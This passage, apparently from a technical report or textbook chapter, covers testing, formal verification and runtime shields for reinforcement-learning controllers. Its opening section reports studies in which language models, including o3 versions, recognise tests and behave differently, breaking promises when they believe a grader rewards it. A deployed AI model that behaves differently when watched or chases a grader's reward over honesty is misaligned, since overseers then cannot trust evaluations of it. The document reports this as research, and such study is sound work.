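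### Agents that can recognise a test

Large language models raise a further problem, because they can often tell from the text they are given that they are being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls it evaluation awareness when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as a result. Even 2,995 clean runs that all look like tests don't show how such a model behaves in situations that look like real use.

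Højmark and colleagues investigated how training can produce a model that behaves differently in testing and in deployment. In reinforcement learning for language models, a program called a grader scores each answer. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards will act identically as long as both aims lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

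They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, depending on what they had read about the grader. Copies of a late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time. So reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed would earn a high score. Developers can learn little from a good score on an honesty test about how such a model will behave in use, where there may be no grader.

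Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely in it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of a coding tool. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but all six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but in only 23% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions.

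Developers can make tests more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool for this, but OpenAI warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next. Measuring whether models recognize tests isn't enough either. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. Developers can instead monitor models in use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

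There is no reason to assume that a small motor controller can tell when it is being tested. The range readings that steer the delivery vehicle don't describe a grader or a test, and its reward didn't depend on working out what a grader wanted. The vehicle may still behave differently on a real floor because real range readings have different errors from simulated ones, but better sensor models or tests on the floor can reveal this ordinary simulator gap. Test recognition becomes a real concern if the team adds a language model that reads the delivery orders and chooses the route, because the model may recognize a test just from an order for a made-up customer at a made-up address.

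## Proofs and runtime protection

An opponent can beat a controller with a single scenario that random tests would almost never produce. A proof covers that scenario too, if the mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings includes it. A program called a verifier attempts the proof by checking a property, such as "the car never hits an obstacle", for all the states in the model together. If the proof fails, some verifiers return a counterexample, which is a state from which the property appears to break. Others map the unsafe regions, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). Developers can train the controller on either, so a verifier can replace sampled tests in the loop. A proof is also stronger than the Pick-to-Learn bound, which only limits how often the controller fails.

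### Following all the states at once

One common kind of proof, reachability analysis, begins with the set S₀ of all possible starting states. If f gives the next state and π is the policy, then the set of states the system can reach one step after S_i is:

$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f(s, \pi(s)) \mid s \in S_i \,\}$$

The verifier repeats this for n steps. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for n steps from every starting state.

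These sets usually contain infinitely many states and have awkward shapes, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler shape, often a box with one range per variable. A safe verdict is still a proof, because the box contains every state the system can reach, but an unsafe verdict is less certain, because the unsafe states in the box may all be ones the system can't reach. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that failing to certify a controller doesn't show that it is unsafe.

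Neural networks make the enclosures looser because the verifier has to allow for every action the network might output anywhere in a box of states. This overestimate can grow from step to step.

### Training on boxes

Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, avoid this problem by making the network choose one action for each box. One of their tasks is Mountain Car, the exercise with a car in a valley. The method works like this:

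1. Divide the state space into boxes. One box might hold all positions from 0 to 0.2 and all velocities from 0 to 0.02.
2. Train the agent with a standard algorithm, but give the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state.
3. For each box, calculate where its action could take the car, and draw an arrow to every box that this region overlaps. The result is a finite map of the car's possible movements.
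4. Run a model checker on the map to test the required properties, such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually".
5. If a property fails, split the boxes where it fails and return to step 2 with the finer division.

Step 5 doesn't check whether a counterexample is real. Splitting a box because of a false counterexample takes extra time, but it can't produce a false proof. Splitting a box along all n of its variables would create 2ⁿ smaller ones, so Trainify splits only along the variables that appear in the property.

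Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six small control tasks with one or two network sizes each, which gave 16 combinations of network and property. Trainify proved the property in all 16. For conventionally trained agents, the existing verifier Verisig 2.0 proved it in only eight. Verisig didn't support the property in six of the other eight cases, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean an agent was unsafe. Three of those eight agents did violate the property in simulation. The Trainify agents had no violations in simulation and earned about as much reward as the conventional ones.

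Each check took between 1.2 seconds and 54 minutes on average on a 32-core workstation. The largest network had three hidden layers of 200 neurons, but network size hardly affects Trainify's running time because it computes only one network action per box. When Jin and colleagues enlarged the Mountain Car network from two layers of 16 neurons to two of 200, Trainify's time for the hilltop property rose from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to 62 minutes.

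The number of state variables matters far more. With 100 intervals per variable, a task with two variables has 10,000 boxes and one with four has 100 million. Jin and colleagues' tasks have two to four variables. The delivery vehicle's policy receives 48 range readings, which would give 10⁹⁶ boxes. Some of the proofs, including the one that the pole in Cart-Pole stays up, also cover only a limited number of steps.

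### Retraining and patching

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples more like a failure library. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing the state with a series of thresholds. When the verifier finds a region that breaks the property, the program traces it back in time to earlier regions, where the agent still has a chance to avoid the failure. Half of the new training episodes start in these earlier regions and half in ordinary starting states. The retrained policy replaces the old one only if it does at least as well in verification.

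In 53 of 60 runs on a version of Mountain Car, this turned an unproven policy into one proven to reach the goal within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The runs weren't fully independent, since each pretrained tree counted twice, once in full and once with redundant branches removed. On Cart-Pole, the number of steps proved safe rose from an average of 63.8 to at least 92.7, still far short of the required 200. With counterexamples, the loop got as far in two rounds on Cart-Pole as it did in ten without them.

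Reward was a poor predictor of what the verifier could prove. It could not prove any of the Cart-Pole policies with near-maximum reward safe for all 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. Some of those policies may have been safe anyway, since the enclosures can cause false alarms.

Retraining can break something else, so Kresse and colleagues patch the controller instead. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. When verification fails, it looks for a different action that would keep the system safe. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks again, since braking can't save a car that is already too close and too fast. It then changes the actions only in the cells concerned. The system may now reach different cells, so ReachECO verifies again from the earliest step that the patch affects. It repaired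 controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and driving a simple car.

### Whether the loop stops, and with what

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose a repair method for ordinary neural networks. Where the Super Mario repair used examples of successful play, theirs uses a second network, the safety critic, which estimates how dangerous a starting state is. Let c(s) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, such as the gap to the car ahead minus 5 metres. The critic learns to predict the worst margin in the whole run:

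$$V(s_0) = \min_{t \in \{0,\dots,T\}} c(s_t)$$

Calculating V exactly takes a full simulation for each state, and adjusting a policy through hundreds of simulated steps is numerically unstable. With the critic, the repair goes as follows:

1. Search for starting states from which the agent becomes unsafe, and add them to a list.
2. Train the critic until it gives a negative value to every state on the list from which the current agent fails.
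3. Adjust the agent to earn as much reward as possible while the critic gives every state on the list a value of at least zero.
4. Simulate the listed states. If the agent still fails from any of them, return to step 2.
5. Search again. If there are new failures, add them and return to step 2.

The critic is imperfect, so step 4 uses the simulator. The repair can also get stuck in a loop. Once the agent has changed, the critic may stop recognising the old behaviour as dangerous, and the agent may then return to it. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training to prevent this. They present no experiments, so it is not yet known how well the method works.

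If step 1 uses a verifier that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, the loop stops only when the agent is safe in the model, but it may never stop. If step 1 uses a search that can miss failures, the loop may stop with an unsafe agent.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when such loops are certain to stop:

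| Model and conditions | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear requirement, worst counterexample each time | Yes |
| Single neuron, linear requirement, worst counterexample each time | Yes |
| Neural network, limited range of inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unlimited range of inputs | No |
| Verifier that returns the first counterexample it finds | No |

Real sensors have a limited range, so the unknown case is the one that applies to most controllers.

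A small example shows how the last case goes wrong. Suppose a model has one setting, θ, and its output θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. Each repair chooses the smallest θ that passes all the counterexamples so far. The correct answer is θ = 1, and a verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would produce it in one repair. But a verifier may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair fixes a genuine counterexample, but θ never gets past 1/2.

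This problem didn't appear when Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of network, including ones for aircraft control and reading handwritten digits. On these larger networks, stopping at the first counterexample was usually faster overall, even though it often took more repairs. However, those requirements concerned single outputs, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's mistake may cause harm only many steps later.

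Developers can force any loop to stop by limiting the number of rounds. König and colleagues allowed five rounds on Mountain Car, and seven of the 60 runs ended without a proof. Kresse and colleagues proved that ReachECO always stops, but it sometimes returns "unknown" instead of a safe controller. Developers who report that a repair has finished should therefore report why it stopped.

### What a proof takes for granted

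Every proof about a controller relies on a model of the world. Trainify assumes that the developers know exactly how the system moves and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a car's tyres grip less than the modelled ones, a proof that the car stops in time doesn't apply to the real car. A verifier can allow for a range of grip, but somebody has to choose the range, and with a wide range the verifier may be unable to prove any controller safe.

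The verifier also has to check the right property. As printed, Trainify's property for Cart-Pole requires the pole's angle to be at most |0.21|. This limits the lean in only one direction, so a verifier would accept a pole that had fallen flat on the other side. The limit was presumably meant to apply to the absolute value of the angle.

The boxes must include every state the system can reach. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the car starts in the box from step 1 and accelerates by 0.001. They give its next velocity as between −0.0035 and 0.0165, but by their own equations it could be as high as 0.0189. This may be only an error in the write-up, but in a real verification, a crash in a missing region could go undetected. ReachECO also encloses the states between decisions, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second that chooses an action every tenth of a second moves 3 metres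 between choices.

Estimating a probability model from test runs, as was done for the delivery vehicle, adds sampling error. Suppose the vehicle passed through some state 100 times and never crashed on the next step. The estimated chance of a crash there is zero, so a model checker will treat a crash as impossible, but by the rule of three the true chance could be nearly 3%.

### Blocking unsafe actions

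Runtime protection works while the controller is in use, so it doesn't require proof that the network always chooses well. One example is a shield, which replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out. Waymo's onboard check of the Driver's paths is similar.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, built a shield for a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten round obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield calculates how much room the vehicle would have left if it braked as hard as possible:

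$$h(x) = \text{distance to the obstacle} - \frac{m v^2}{2F_b}$$

Here m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F_b its maximum braking force. As long as h is at least zero, the vehicle can still stop in time. The shield chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, under the condition that:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of the remaining room the vehicle may use up in one step. With γ = 0.2, the vehicle can use at most a fifth.

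Shields can only enforce the rules somebody gives them. On the small grid, the agent with a rule against collisions never collided, but it never reached its goal either. A shield also has to intervene while a safe action is still available.

### Handing over to a backup

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design with a neural controller, a simpler backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switch. The switch gives the backup full control if the network's next action would lead to a state from which the backup could no longer guarantee safety. The engineers therefore have to prove only that the backup and the switch work, which is much easier than proving anything about the network.

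On a small rover, the backup controller brakes to a stop and then looks for a safe direction. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a margin of 1 centimetre for the gaps between sensors gives a threshold of 0.41 metres. If the next action would bring an obstacle closer than that, the switch gives control to the backup. It returns control to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

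While the backup controller drives the rover, a program retrains the network. At each step it computes the action the network would have taken, simulates the result and adds it to the training data. Actions that would have triggered the switch receive a large penalty, but the rover never carries them out.

Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions, and the backup took over in 456 of those runs. They then tested the network alone on 1,000 runs, ending each run as soon as the network chose an action that would have triggered the switch. That happened in 100 runs before the retraining and in eight after it. Runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The retraining took about 71,000 updates, and three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less. But the obstacles never moved, so the test mostly measures how well the network learned one course. Eight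 failures in 1,000 runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.4%.

Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup can only turn off the pump, because an excessive dose can't be undone. The network triggered the switch to the backup in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The improvement is so large partly because they had deliberately undertrained the first version.

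In both cases, the guarantee depends on accurate sensors and a correct model of the rover or the patient. If a patient reacts to insulin more strongly than the model predicts, the switch may act too late. Because the network keeps changing after release, the safety argument has to depend on the backup and the switch, not on the network's results at the gate.

### Agents that come to rely on protection

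Developers can also switch the protection on during training so that the agent never does anything dangerous while it learns, but the agent may then never learn what to avoid. Phan and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum, replaced every dangerous action with a safe one, and let the agents learn only from the replacements. Without the protection, these agents chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps. Agents that received a penalty for each dangerous action never chose one in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

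Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, studied this with 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each set-up. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In some set-ups, the protection looked up whether a state was in a set of safe states worked out beforehand. In others, it simulated the backup controller at every step to see whether the backup could still keep the system safe. These are the docking results for agents trained with PPO and a backup controller:

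| Task and type of protection | Penalty when the protection steps in | Success with protection | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulated backup | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, simulated backup | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions, safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
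| Two dimensions, safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

The agents in the first row relied heavily on the protection. Whether agents developed this reliance depended partly on the random seed. A penalty made it less likely but did not always prevent it.

Success here means only that the spacecraft docked, so comparing success rates alone would miss speed violations. Without the protection, the agents in the fifth row broke a speed limit on about 155 steps per run, in runs that averaged 230 steps. With the penalty, the figure was about one.

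Across the experiments, penalising violations without using runtime protection was consistently among the best ways to train an agent that would later have to run without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than preventing dangerous actions during training. If a real machine has to stay safe while it learns, they recommend combining the protection with a penalty. Developers who do this should test the agent both with and without the protection during development.

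### Predicting trouble

SMARLA, a monitoring tool, needs only past runs and the agent's Q-values, which are the rewards the agent expects from each possible action, whereas shields and backup controllers need a model of the machine. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) groups states with similar Q-values, as the same team's failure search STARLA does. A classifier learns which groups tend to appear in runs that end in a violation. During a new run, the classifier updates the probability of a violation at every step, and SMARLA raises the alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability reaches 50%.

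They tested it on 1,000 random runs of each of three agents:

| Task | Violations | Predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Motorway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3.1 |

In the motorway task, which is the closest to real use, SMARLA missed about a third of the crashes. More than half of its alarms were false, and it gave only about three steps of warning on average. Zolfagharian and colleagues didn't connect the alarm to a braking system, so the study doesn't measure how many crashes the tool would prevent.

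False alarms would be a bigger problem with a safer agent. About 6% of the motorway runs ended in a crash. If only 1 in 1,000 did, and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 70 false alarms for every crash it predicted. The developers would also have fewer crashes to train the monitor on. As published, SMARLA works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as changing lanes or braking, not for those that set a steering angle directly.

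### When the machine changes

A shield can become unsafe without any change to its software. Stolz and colleagues trained five policies on a vehicle with a mass of 1 and a maximum braking force of 2, in the simulation's units. At a speed of 2, that vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop, or 4 if wear reduces its braking force to 0.5. A shield that still uses the old braking force will then brake far too late.

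The researchers varied the mass, braking force and acceleration force one at a time, and ran each policy 100 times at every setting. With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often and the vehicle did worse at its task. Also retraining the policies improved results when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference in many other settings.

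For this vehicle, correcting the shield mattered more for safety than retraining the agent. Stolz and colleagues expect retraining to matter more for complex machines. Their simulator gave the shield the exact new values, but on a real car, somebody has to notice that the brakes have worn and measure by how much. Until then, the shield needs a cautious estimate, which reduces performance somewhat.

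### Testing, proof and protection compared

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out scenarios | An upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | A frozen agent, and independent scenarios drawn as they occur in use | 2,995 clean runs to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and more for lower rates |
| Proof | The property holds for every state in the model, often for a limited number of steps | A correct model and property, and boxes that leave nothing out | Up to 54 minutes per check in Trainify, with a number of boxes that multiplies with each state variable |
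| Shield or backup controller | No action that the model counts as unsafe reaches the machine | An up-to-date model, accurate sensors, and a safe action whenever one is needed | Building and proving the protection, slower or unfinished tasks, and updates when the machine changes |
| Violation predictor | Nothing, though it may give early warning | Future failures that resemble past ones, and something that can act on the alarm | Recorded failures to train on, and false alarms |

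A team can combine these methods, but it can't simply multiply their failure rates, because their failures can be correlated, as with separately written flight programs. If the training simulator and the shield both overestimate grip, they will tend to fail on the same wet road.

The acceptance test should therefore use the agent and its protection together, as the team will deploy them. Even then, a clean result may be weak evidence that the protection works. If the shield intervened in 20 of 2,995 clean runs, only those 20 tested it, and it could still fail in up to 13.9% of the runs where the agent needs it.
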